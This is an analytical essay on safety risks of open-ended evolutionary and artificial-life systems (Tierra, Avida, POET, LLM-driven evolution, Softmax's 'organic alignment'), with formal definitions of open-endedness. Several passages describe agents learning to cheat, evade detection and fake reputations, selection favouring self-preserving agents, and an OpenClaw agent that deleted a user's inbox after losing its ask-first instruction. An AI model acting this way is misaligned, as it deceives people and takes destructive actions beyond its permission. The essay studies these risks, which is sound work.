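# Safety risks of open-ended and artificial-life environments for evolving agents

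## What these environments are and how they produce agents

Open-ended and artificial-life environments are simulated worlds that keep producing new challenges and new agents, usually through variation and selection. An agent here is any program that acts on its surroundings, such as a string of 80 machine instructions or a neural network that moves a robot's legs. The idea comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes, such as reproduction and evolution, in software, robots or chemistry. Machine-learning researchers have adopted it, partly because biological evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence.

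Researchers disagree about what such worlds would produce if they became much richer. Some expect social life in them to produce agents that deal well with others. Others expect unplanned capabilities and goals that nobody chose. Still others think the outcome depends heavily on whether people keep control of the breeding. Much of this disagreement depends on how the worlds work: what varies, what a new variant inherits, and who or what determines which variants reproduce.

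### Variation, heredity and selection

*Avida*, Ofria and Wilke's chapter on the software platform of that name, takes three requirements for evolution from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: replication, variation and differences in fitness. Replication must include heredity, so that offspring resemble their parents, including in the ways those parents differ from others. Fitness means how many descendants a variant leaves relative to its rivals. None of these requirements depends on cells or DNA, so a computer can meet them.

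A small reproductive advantage can spread through a population quickly. If one program in a thousand has a mutation that lets it leave 10 per cent more offspring per generation than the rest, the ratio of mutants to non-mutants starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The mutants become the majority after 73 generations. Ofria and Wilke say their system runs about 20,000 generations a day for a population of 10,000 programs on a desktop computer. At that rate, the mutants would become the majority in just over five minutes.

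*Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes how, in Avida, some mutations have no effect on fitness, and most of the others slow a program's copying or destroy its ability to copy itself. A mutation only occasionally speeds up reproduction, and selection is the spread of these rare mutations through the population.

### Tierra: programs that copy themselves

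Tierra was the first system of this kind to work. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) presented it as an attempt to create life in a computer rather than to simulate it. A year earlier, Steen Rasmussen had built a world of self-copying programs with a faulty copy command, and the programs soon wrote code into one another until no working replicator remained. To prevent this, Thomas Ray gave every program exclusive rights to write in its own stretch of memory, though any program could still read and run its neighbours' code.

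Memory in Tierra plays the part of living space, and processor time the part of energy. Ray set aside a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions, which he called the soup, and placed in it a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which could copy itself and do nothing else. His companion paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, gives the details of a cycle:

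1. The ancestor searches memory for the marker patterns at its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to find its length.
2. It obtains a free block of that length for a daughter program.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time. Here variation enters, because the system flips a random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At a lower rate, it also flips bits anywhere in the soup.
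4. It executes a "divide" instruction. The parent loses the right to write in the daughter's block, and the daughter gets a virtual processor of its own.
5. The operating system goes round the whole population, running each program for a short slice of time.
6. Once programs fill 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts to delete them from the top of a queue. Newborn programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when its instructions produce errors.

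Tierra's ancestor program executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one. After about 400,000 instructions, some 375 programs fill the shared memory, called the soup, and new programs need space freed by the deaths of others. A variant that copies itself in fewer steps then leaves more descendants than its rivals. Selection comes entirely from the shortage of memory and processor time, because Tierra's code doesn't define what makes a program good. Shorter genomes spread under this pressure, and so did parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code.

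The design of the programming language mattered as much as the scarcity. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, so Ray wrote a language of 32 instructions in which a program finds a place in memory by searching for a matching pattern instead of using a numerical address. A mutated program still has a fair chance of doing something. Without that tolerance, copying errors would not have produced working variants for selection to act on.

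### Avida: rewards for set tasks

Programs in Tierra could prosper only by replicating faster. In 1992 Chris Adami tried to make them solve mathematical problems he chose, by giving extra processor time to any program whose output was, for example, the sum of two of its inputs. He succeeded with some simple tasks but found Tierra limiting. The next year he, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began to build Avida, which *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes as the most widely used digital system for studying evolution.

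Avida's programs copy themselves, with errors. They live in a fixed number of cells, one program per cell, and a new copy usually takes over an occupied cell, killing the program there. In the default setup, this is the only way programs die.

Avida adds a quantity called merit, which sets the speed of a program's virtual processor. A program with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same time. Programs can read numbers from the environment, compute with them and write out the result. When the result matches a task on the experimenter's list, the program's merit rises. The default list holds nine logic operations. If performing one of them doubles a program's merit but makes its copying cycle 10 per cent longer, the program reproduces about 1.8 times as fast.

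The system checks only the answer and leaves the method to evolution. Fortuna and colleagues explain why random changes can produce a working method. The language contains one logic instruction, NAND, whose output is false only when both its inputs are true, and chains of NANDs can produce every other logic function. Feeding the same number into both inputs gives NOT, and applying NOT to the output of another NAND gives AND. Each step can raise merit by itself if the experimenter rewards it, so a lineage can reach hard tasks by way of easier ones.

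### POET: environments that evolve alongside their agents

In Avida, the experimenter's list of tasks stays fixed. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, made the challenges evolve too. Their test world is a two-dimensional obstacle course for a simulated two-legged robot. A few numbers specify each course's stump height, gap width, stair height, number of stairs and ground roughness. POET pairs each course with its own small neural network, which controls the robot's hips and knees.

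The run begins with flat ground and a network with random weights, and then repeats three operations.

POET makes new courses by randomly changing the numbers that define existing ones. It only does this to courses on which the paired robot already scores at least 200, since harder versions of a course that nothing can yet cross would be of little use. POET then tests each new course and discards it if the paired network scores below 50, which means the course is too hard to learn from, or above 300, which means it is too easy. It gives priority to novel courses and removes the oldest ones when the population exceeds its cap.

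The second operation trains every network on its own course. The score rewards forward movement, subtracts a little for tilting and for effort, and takes off 100 points for a fall. For the training itself Wang and colleagues used an evolution strategy, a method that resembles breeding in miniature. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $E$ for the score, each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

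The algorithm makes $n$ copies of the network (512 in the experiment), adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ of size $\sigma$ to each copy's weights, scores every copy, and shifts the original network's weights in the direction of the noise that led to high scores. The constant $\alpha$ sets the length of the shift.

The third operation is transfer. At intervals, POET tests networks from other courses on each course and replaces the course's current network if one of them does better. A gait learned on a course with stumps may allow further progress on a course full of gaps where the current network has stopped improving.

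Transfer turned out to be essential. Wang and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and ran the same training method on each from scratch five times. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 points at which a course counts as solved. The robots learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still, because this avoided the penalty for falling. POET had reached its solutions by training robots on other courses along the way, and nobody had known in advance which courses would help.

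POET's challenges come from terrain, while Tierra's came largely from other programs. Each new parasite changed the conditions for its hosts, and each resistant host changed them for the parasites. A sequence of new challenges that agents create by adapting to one another is usually called an autocurriculum.

### Language models as the source of variation

All three systems make random changes, such as flipping a bit or nudging a stump height, without regard to what the program or course is for, and most of the results are useless. Large language models have changed this. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that a model trained on a lot of human text and code can make meaningful changes from the start.

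Systems that evolve candidates with a language model use the same basic loop as older evolutionary systems. A system keeps an archive of candidates, which may be programs, prompts or reward functions. It gives one or more of them to a language model and asks for a variation, then tests the result and keeps it if it is good or different enough. Each new candidate inherits traits through its parent's text. Hughes and colleagues' examples include FunSearch, which evolved programs that yielded new mathematical results, and Eureka, which evolved the code of reward functions for training robot controllers.

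A language model can also take over part of the selection, by judging which candidates are good or interesting. Because it has learned from human writing, it can stand in for human taste, which blind evolution had no easy way to do. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe language models as general-purpose backbones for open-ended evolution, which let agents generate, evaluate and refine behaviour with minimal human involvement. They find such methods used in programming, scientific discovery and generating game worlds. The model writes the mutations, though people may still write the tests.

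### What "open-ended" means

Researchers used the word "open-ended" loosely for decades. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a definition based on an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. Roughly, a system is open-ended if its products keep surprising a fixed observer but become more predictable to an observer who studies more of its history.

Formally, a system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$ An artifact can be anything the observer tracks, such as an aircraft design, a strategy for the game of Go, or an obstacle course together with its walker. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer has a model of the system, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the model's error in predicting a later artifact $X_T$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the system's randomness.

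The first condition is novelty:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

If the observer's knowledge is fixed at any moment $t$, then for every future artifact there is a later one that the observer would predict even worse.

The second condition is learnability:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

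Choose any artifact. An observer who has seen more of the history before it predicts it better than one who has seen less.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate novelty and learnability with a student who follows a research laboratory's papers. Someone who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, so the work is novel. It is also learnable, because reading the earlier papers makes the later ones less surprising.

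Television noise shows why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. Every frame of static is different, but an observer soon learns that all patterns of dots are equally likely. From then on, later frames are on average no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the static doesn't meet the novelty condition. If someone keeps changing the channel to a new, unrelated random source, the surprises continue, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence doesn't meet the learnability condition.

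Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A perfect Go player would find nothing new in the strategies of a Go program in training, while an average player would eventually be unable to learn from them. A system can also be open-ended for only a limited time. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, a DeepMind agent that trains on billions of task variants in a simulated three-dimensional world, stays novel to a human observer for about a month of training. POET also counts as open-ended, because mutation keeps producing unfamiliar courses, but each mutation is small enough that a course's ancestors are a good guide to its features. It would stop being open-ended once its walkers had mastered every terrain that its handful of numbers can describe.

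The learnability condition is strict because every additional artifact must improve the predictions. Hughes and colleagues concede this and suggest a weaker variant, which requires only that more history be unlikely to make the predictions worse. Sheth and colleagues adopt the original definition for their work on safety and base an argument from unpredictability on its novelty condition.

### Three levels of objective

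A definition based on surprise does not specify what anyone wants from the system or what the agents inside it pursue. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish three levels in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. The ideal objective is what the environment's designer hopes to get from it, including safety. The explicit incentive is what the environment actually rewards or allows to reproduce. The agent incentive is what an agent produced by the environment pursues.

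Their main example is human evolution, which they treat as if someone had set it up to produce a beneficial general intelligence. That would be the ideal objective. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, with no reference to intelligence or benefit. The agent incentives are human desires. Hunger and sexual desire were good proxies for survival and reproduction in the environments where they evolved, but people do not pursue reproduction as such, as their use of birth control shows. Where food is plentiful, the appetite that once prevented starvation contributes to obesity.

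Gaps can therefore open in two places. The first is between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive, because the designer has to guess which incentive will serve the objective. In ordinary machine learning this gap is usually narrow, because someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended system the incentive is more like a hypothesis about which pressures will eventually and indirectly produce the desired result, and Ecoffet and colleagues expect it to be harder to control for that reason. The second gap, between explicit and agent incentives, appears when conditions change and a proxy no longer leads to the same outcome.

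Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the second gap can also be beneficial. They suggest that people who pursued only reproduction would have abandoned love, justice and creative work as inefficient. On this view, most of what is morally valuable in human life exists because human desires diverged from the incentive that produced them. A designer of artificial agents might fear or hope for the same divergence.

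In this scheme, only agents that can themselves learn have agent incentives, so it would be a stretch to attribute any to 80 instructions of machine code. Not every failure reflects a gap between levels either. The robots that stood still in front of the obstacles would have scored more by crossing them, so the incentive was right but the training got stuck.

### Breeder and ecosystem settings

Explicit incentives can come from people or from circumstances. In a breeder setting, people choose the selection criteria and control which variants reproduce, as dog breeders do. In an ecosystem setting, selection comes from the surroundings and nobody controls reproduction, as with rats in a city.

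Ray made a similar distinction in 1991, though not in these terms. Most evolutionary programs of the time treated their candidates as passive data, which the simulator mutated, scored and copied according to built-in criteria. The standard genetic algorithm still works this way. It generates candidates, scores them, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. Ray wrote that selection by built-in criteria "can never be as creative as natural selection". He wanted organisms that could replicate themselves, because he thought only then could they find ways to survive that no designer had thought of.

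People who control the criteria do not always control the copying. In POET they control both, because Wang and colleagues fixed the thresholds and a walker cannot copy itself. In Avida the experimenter writes the list of rewarded tasks, but the programs copy themselves, and a program that performs none of the tasks can still reproduce.

Tierra is nearest to the ecosystem end, though not quite at it. Its programs reproduced without human control inside the simulation, but Ray still controlled the simulation itself. He could change how processor time depended on a program's length, so that selection favoured long programs, short ones or neither, and he could switch the computer off.

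### Social competence and prosocial disposition

Among agents that live with other agents, social competence is distinct from a prosocial disposition. Social competence is the ability to achieve one's ends among other agents, whether by cooperation or by manipulation. A prosocial disposition is a tendency to benefit others or keep agreements even when the agent would gain by defecting. A skilled con artist is socially competent without being prosocial, and an honest neighbour can still be tactless.

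An agent that cares only about its score can be hard to tell apart by behaviour from one that keeps its word on principle. Suppose each trades for ten rounds with a partner who stops trading for good once cheated. Honest trade earns 3 points a round, and cheating earns 5 points once. Both agents will trade honestly for nine rounds, because the score-driven agent would lose more in future trade than it gained by cheating early. In the last round there is no future trade to lose, so the score-driven agent cheats and finishes with 32 points, while the principled agent finishes with 30. If partners could recognise the two types beforehand and refused to trade with the score-driven agent, the principled agent would score higher.

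Ecoffet and colleagues discuss a more general claim, the orthogonality thesis, associated with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong. It holds that an agent's goals are independent of how well it can pursue them. Applied to social life, the thesis would mean that an agent could become arbitrarily good at reading, persuading and working with others without acquiring any concern for them. The thesis concerns only which agents are possible, while how often a given environment would produce each kind depends on what that environment rewards.

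## The case that social pressure makes agents socially competent

The best-developed case for training agents with other agents began as an argument about intelligence. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argued that learning programs stop becoming more intelligent because most of them train alone. Others made the claim about safety, taking a similar view of social life as a reason to expect agents that could live alongside people.

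### The problem problem

Leibo and colleagues start with a game in which a single player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. They then add a second player, who places a white stone after each black one. White's stones block black's expansion, and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years. The board is the same size, so all the extra difficulty comes from the opponent.

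They define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. On that definition, an agent that trains alone can become only as capable as its environments require, so a researcher who wants a more capable agent has to build more environments. This work is like designing video games and is too slow to scale. The engineering problem of producing enough interesting environments to learn from is called the "problem problem". POET's mutating obstacle courses are a limited way around it.

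Other agents provide another way around the problem. Leibo and colleagues argue that life solved its own version of it because every species is part of the environment of other species. For example, early photosynthesising organisms put most of the oxygen into the atmosphere, and the many organisms that later came to depend on oxygen were adapting to a change other organisms had made.

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about data. A program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped start quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. To go beyond existing knowledge, a system must generate new data, and a solitary learner is bad at this. In a small, unchanging world, it settles into the actions that bring reward, sees nothing new and stops improving. Other agents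 keep changing what it sees, which gives it new data to learn from.

The argument has hardly changed since. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) repeats that a lone agent has no incentive to improve once it has mastered its task, while agents that learn together keep pushing one another to adapt. In theory, innovation could then keep growing, limited only by the strategies the environment allows and the agents' capacity to learn.

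### How one group's choice becomes another group's lesson

An agent in a simulated world has to learn to carry out a choice like "cooperate" or "defect" through a long series of small movements, whereas a player in textbook game theory simply picks one. Leibo and colleagues build their argument on this difference. When some agents change strategy, the best response for the others changes too, and the others may not yet know how to perform it.

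Common land is one of their standard cases. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each can add one cow beyond the agreed number. The cow is worth 1 point to its owner and eats grass worth 3 points, a loss that all ten share equally. The owner therefore loses 0.3 points and comes out 0.7 ahead. If all ten add a cow, each gains 1 point, loses 3 and ends up 2 points worse off. No herder can prevent this alone, because one herder's restraint barely helps the grass.

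Now some of the herders begin to patrol, and anyone they catch with an extra cow loses 2 points. If the patrols catch half of the offenders, the expected penalty is 1 point, more than the 0.7 that the cow brings in. The over-grazers can give up the extra cow, or they can learn to hide it, which they previously had no reason to do, for example by grazing it in the woods at night. If the patrols then catch only one offender in five, the expected penalty falls to 0.4 points and the extra cow is worth keeping again. The patrols in turn have to learn to track cattle in the dark, so both groups learn skills that nobody planned to teach them.

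Leibo and colleagues call this exploration by exploitation. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward, researchers usually assume that an agent must give up some immediate reward to try new things. The over-grazers try new things without giving up any reward, because they pursue the best payoff available and the payoffs change.

The patrols also create a second dilemma. Suppose a watcher gives up 0.5 points to work a shift that deters one extra cow. The village as a whole gains 1.5 points, but the watcher saves only 0.3 and ends up 0.2 down, so every herder would rather someone else did the watching. The villagers could punish those who shirk, but then someone has to do the punishing. Leibo and colleagues think that solving one social dilemma generally leads to another elsewhere. This is bad for the village but useful to anyone who wants a long supply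 of increasingly hard social problems.

Some models avoid the regress, for example by letting a herder who shirks lose reputation in other dealings. Leibo and colleagues reply that agents then have a reason to inflate their reputations. The reply is fair, but it should worry anyone who hopes for well-behaved agents, because hiding cattle and faking a good reputation are two of the skills agents would learn on this account.

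### Rivals, partners and the group itself

Challenges from rivals are the easiest to produce. A beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win, and so would never receive a reward to learn from. Two beginners who play each other always face an opponent of about the right strength. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself for 40 days. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which DeepMind's David Silver recalls that the program rediscovered corner patterns that human players had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for patterns of its own. Leading human players now study the new patterns.

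Rivals can also apply pressure through their numbers. Leibo and some of the same colleagues designed a training method in which a subpopulation grows in proportion to its success. A winning strategy therefore spreads to more agents, who use up whatever made it win.

Partners are harder to learn from, because useful joint behaviour rarely arises by accident. If each of two agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stumbling on its half of a joint manoeuvre, the chance that both do so at once is one in a million. Partners must also trust each other, and Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) point out in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* that forming an alliance is itself a social dilemma, since either ally may gain by breaking the joint plan. Long relationships make it worthwhile to return favours but also, according to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues,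 to cheat selectively, detect cheats and evade detection.

Challenges from within a group threaten its ability to act as one. Examples include the shared pasture and cancer, in which cells stop serving the body and multiply for themselves. An agent can respond to a rival by changing its own behaviour, but these internal problems are solved only when a large enough share of the members change together, usually under a system of rules. Competition between groups can help by bringing the members' interests closer together. For example, an insect colony with little internal conflict tends to beat one with more.

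None of these sources is certain to keep producing anything new. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, a population can cycle through the same three strategies, relearning what it has forgotten. Designers of self-play systems guard against this by matching each agent with many of its older versions as well as the latest. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite evidence that arms races between two players with opposed interests still stall, because the range of worthwhile strategies shrinks as the players improve.

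Leibo and colleagues answer "Perhaps not" when they ask whether autocurricula will produce enough variety. They also acknowledge that the same mechanisms should work just as well for other animals. They explain the difference by humans' exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets solutions accumulate. If they are right, agents need other agents to interact with and also a way to keep and pass on what they learn. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) suggests that current methods are weak at this, because agents that trained beside an expert did not do significantly better than agents that trained alone, though they did benefit from tools that others had made.

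### The argument from human evolution

Humans are the only known case in which social life went along with both high intelligence and large-scale cooperation. Leibo and colleagues draw on several theories of how this happened, some much more flattering to humans than others.

Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that the main pressure on human intelligence was the need to manipulate other members of the group in order to climb its hierarchy. As group members became cleverer, manipulating them took more intelligence, and this race continued until anatomy stopped the brain from growing. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe a similar race in prediction, in which each individual gains by predicting others better and by becoming harder to predict.

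Another theory, self-domestication, gives punishment the main role. Larger groups give people more chances to break norms and live off others' work. One kind of norm-breaking is reactive, or impulsive, aggression, especially among young men. Small-scale societies have often punished it collectively, frequently with death, which over many generations would have made aggressive people rarer. Calmer groups tolerate non-kin, which leaves more room for communication and perhaps for language. Language then makes punishment easier to coordinate, and gossip makes reputations more accurate, so punishment falls on the right people more often.

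Culture adds a third loop. Crowding makes people compete for the same resources, competition leads them to develop new techniques, and others copy the techniques that work. Better techniques support a larger population, in which a skill is less likely to be lost through the death of the only person who has mastered it.

Together, these theories make a serious case. For a very long time, people who could not read others, earned a bad reputation or ignored the rules did poorly, and humans became, on the whole, good at living in groups without anyone having to write out a list of correct behaviour. Artificial agents that developed under similar pressures might acquire the same abilities, including the ability to pick up norms that no programmer had specified. Gemp and colleagues regard this last ability as necessary for any agent that will interact with people in society.

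The case depends on the simulated pressures resembling the human ones in the ways that mattered, and nobody knows for certain which ways those were. It also depends on skills learned among programs working on people. Even if both conditions hold, the agents would be socially competent but not necessarily prosocial.

### From competence to goodwill

A San Francisco start-up called Softmax openly takes the further step. Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax* describes a ten-person company founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. In it, Shear claims that general principles govern alignment in any group of intelligent learners, whether ants in a colony, people on a team or cells in a body. He and his colleagues use "alignment" to mean that individuals share fundamental goals.

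Softmax's *scaling alignment*, the company's mission essay of April 2025, contrasts two ways of aligning AI. The usual way is control, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. The essay argues that this works until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter. Control therefore works best while AI is weak, when people least need control. Under what Softmax calls organic alignment, agents that depend on one another come to share the goal of the group's flourishing, and a smarter agent is better at keeping itself aligned. The company plans to begin with small groups in simple game-like worlds, treat each aligned group as a larger agent, and repeat the process until the agents can align with humans. It has since opened multiplayer leagues to people and their coding agents. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* justifies the leagues by restating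 the problem problem, complaining that today's AIs train on "static, single-player problem sets".

Softmax holds that agents which have not yet formed a whole must first cooperate through trade and game theory, and that this interdependence is "the seed of care". It asserts this link between depending on others and caring about them without demonstrating it. A score-driven trader that deals honestly for nine rounds and cheats in the tenth also depends on its partner, but nothing in the arrangement requires it to care about that partner.

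Biology gives some reason to doubt that trade alone would make agents socially competent. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that cooperating animals do not learn to solve social dilemmas from scratch. In mammals, the hormone oxytocin surges at birth and during nursing, and triggers the release of other chemicals that help mother and infant become attached. Pair bonds, friendships and cooperation in groups build on this older mechanism. If that is right, human goodwill owes much to the care of helpless young, which is missing from a world that contains only rivals, trading partners and fines. A supporter could answer by building such care into the system. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues favour engineering some parts of such a system and letting others emerge, though their aim is to produce innovation.

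Self-domestication has a different weakness. It removes people who lose their tempers in public, but it does much less about those who plan carefully and don't get caught. It also works only while the group can overpower any single member. *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the poster asked Shear whether his scheme would stay stable if attackers had too great an advantage over defenders. Shear had already granted that every agent must keep aligning itself and that any step can go wrong. He said that failures of organic alignment "look like cancer", while failures of control look like coups. Bodies survive most rogue cells, but a rogue cell is no cleverer than its neighbours, whereas a rogue agent could be.

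Multicellular life, one of Softmax's best examples of organic alignment, also gives reason for doubt. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that organisms tend to become simpler when they become parts of a larger whole. Cells in tissues lose the ability to live alone, and specialised castes of social insects have smaller brains. Simple members are easier to control, even if clever ones may be more useful to the whole. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that smarter agents align more reliably. Human society is a more encouraging precedent, because its members have stayed clever and move between overlapping groups, while institutions use reputation, punishment and pay to align their interests.

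When competition between groups produces cooperation, the cooperation is among members of the same group. A population of agents could learn to treat one another well and still treat people as part of the environment. Softmax's plan brings humans in at the end, when the agents are already powerful. The case would be stronger if people belonged to the group from the start.

### Agents that outgrow the pressure that made them

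Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest that agents might outgrow their explicit incentive, as humans outgrew the pursuit of reproduction. This offers a reason for hope even if the original pressure was not benign.

In their account, reason makes this possible. It evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people then used it to ask where their desires came from and whether those desires were worth having, and they built cultures and institutions around other ends. Much work on AI safety assumes an agent that cannot question its goals in this way. The standard example is a machine told to make paperclips, which turns every available resource into paperclips even though it can understand how trivial the goal is. The danger comes from combining great ability with a slightly wrong objective. The explicit incentive of an open-ended system will very likely be at least slightly wrong,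 so an agent that can question that incentive might be safer than one that can't.

The difficulty is that the paperclip machine in the same illustration understands that its goal is trivial and pursues it anyway. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis, which allows for such a machine, has relatively strong philosophical support. Humans may have come to question their goals because they began with many conflicting desires, and an evolved agent need not begin that way.

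Whether evolved agents would share human values also depends a good deal on whether moral realism is true, meaning that some ethical claims hold whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is, agents that reason well may be more likely to reach the same moral judgments as people. Otherwise, their reasoning could lead them to any moral view. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether evolved agents would share human values or respect the moral worth of humans. They propose approaching the question through human history, by asking how morality evolved, how inevitable it was, and which pressures would have made it more or less likely.

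This hope fits poorly with the argument from social pressure. A cooperative upbringing is valuable to the extent that agents keep what it taught them, and agents that outgrow their upbringing may also stop cooperating. An agent that discovered it keeps promises because a simulation penalized breaking them might decide the habit was still worth having, or it might drop it.

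## The case that open-ended evolution is an unsafe way to build agents

If evolved agents can lose the habits their environment taught them, their builders cannot be sure what they will become. Several researchers think this risk is not worth taking, and they give three independent arguments. The first is that nobody can foresee what an open-ended system will produce. The second is that selection can leave agents with goals that neither the designer nor selection itself favoured. The third is that when agents compete to reproduce, the ones that put their own survival ahead of human interests may spread furthest.

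### Nobody can foresee what the system will make

Sheth and colleagues derive unpredictability from the novelty condition in the definition of open-endedness. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An open-ended system keeps producing artifacts that are harder and harder to predict from what people know today.
2. To certify a system as safe, people have to estimate the harm its future artifacts will do.
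3. An estimate made today is no guide to artifacts that people cannot predict today.
4. So no safety certificate issued today covers the system's whole future.

To reach the first premise, they turn prediction error into probability. Let $P_t(X_T)$ be the probability that an observer who has seen $t$ artifacts gives to the artifact that later appears at time $T$. If lower error goes with higher probability, the novelty condition becomes

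$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[P_t(X_T)] > \mathbb{E}[P_t(X_{T'})]$$

For any future artifact, there is a later one that today's observer thinks even less likely.

They then let $h(X_T)$, which is never negative, stand for the harm an artifact does, and $M_t$ for what the observer has learned from the first $t$ artifacts. The risk that the observer sees in a future artifact is

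$$R_t(X_T) = \mathbb{E}[h(X_T)\mid M_t]$$

An artifact counts as acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than some threshold $\epsilon$. Safety certification fails over time if

$$\exists\, t<T<T':\quad R_t(X_T)\le\epsilon \ \text{ and }\ R_t(X_{T'})>\epsilon$$

Most of the discoveries made by an open-ended scientific system may be harmless, but one could help someone build a dangerous biological agent, and nobody can tell at the start which one it will be. Ordinary reinforcement learning is easier to predict, because an agent trained on a fixed reward will probably do things that earn a high reward. An open-ended system has no fixed reward on which to base such a prediction.

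The first premise is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing $t$ artifacts is $2-2^{-(T-t)}$. The error is 1.5 for the next artifact, 1.75 for the one after that, and never reaches 2. Later artifacts are always harder to predict, and seeing more artifacts always makes a given one easier to predict, so the system meets the definition of open-ended. But the error for the next artifact is always 1.5, so an inspector who checked every artifact as it arrived would never get worse at predicting the next one.

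The definition also allows the opposite. If the error is $T-t/2$, watching still helps, but the error in predicting the next artifact rises from 1.5 for the second artifact to 50.5 for the hundredth. Learnability guarantees only that an observer who keeps watching predicts better than one who has stopped. Whether that observer predicts well enough will differ from one system to another.

Sheth and colleagues also make a small mistake when they infer lower probability from higher error, because they compare averages. Suppose the observer always gives one artifact a probability of 0.5, and gives a later one 0.9 four times out of five and 0.001 the fifth time. By the usual logarithmic measure, the later artifact has about twice the average error (1.47 against 0.69), though its average probability is higher (0.72 against 0.5). This matters little, since the condition on error is worrying enough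 by itself.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from novelty to harm. POET could keep inventing obstacle courses for as long as its terrain allowed without hurting anyone, because nothing it makes leaves the simulation. Here $h$ is zero for every artifact, so certification never fails. The argument needs a further premise about what the system can make and where its products go. Suppose a system designs molecules, and one in 10,000 does serious harm, but nobody can tell which. If the system releases 10,000 of them, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing serious harm at least once, which is a good reason to worry about it.

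Sheth and colleagues concede this point for alignment. They define a similar failure, in which an early artifact fits human values and a later one doesn't, and grant that it cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone. The same is true of harm, which enters their formula as a separate function.

Both risks in the formula for failed certification are estimates made at time $t$, so the observer it describes already expects the later artifact to be too dangerous. A careful developer could act on that warning. The formula misses the worse case, in which an artifact looks safe at time $t$ but turns out to be harmful. To capture that case, it would have to compare the early estimate with a later one or with the actual harm.

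Their real-life example comes from OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. An agent was working on a user's email when its working memory filled up, and the software discarded an earlier instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. The case shows that a long-running agent can fail in ways few people would have predicted. It has little to do with open-endedness, though, because the agent was doing an ordinary task and had lost an instruction.

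### The claimed trade-off between safety, speed and novelty

Unpredictability is one of seven risks in Sheth and colleagues' taxonomy. Developers may lose control, because guidance that suited an early agent can stop working once both the agent and its environment have changed. Agents may become misaligned, because nobody specifies their values and because components that behave well separately can interact badly. Investigators may be unable to trace a failure to its cause, because small early differences grow until no one can reproduce the run. The search can also waste a lot of computing. FunSearch, for example, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins. The social risks include discoveries that arrive faster than institutions can adapt to them, and harm for which nobody is clearly responsible.

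Finally, Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two "necessarily degrades the third". They call this trade-off structural but offer no proof. The definition of open-endedness doesn't mention speed, and they give no measure of speed that would let anyone derive the trade-off.

Taken literally, the claim is false for any badly run system. For example, if a developer's filter is slow, blocks harmless new designs and lets dangerous ones through, a better filter would improve speed, novelty and safety together.

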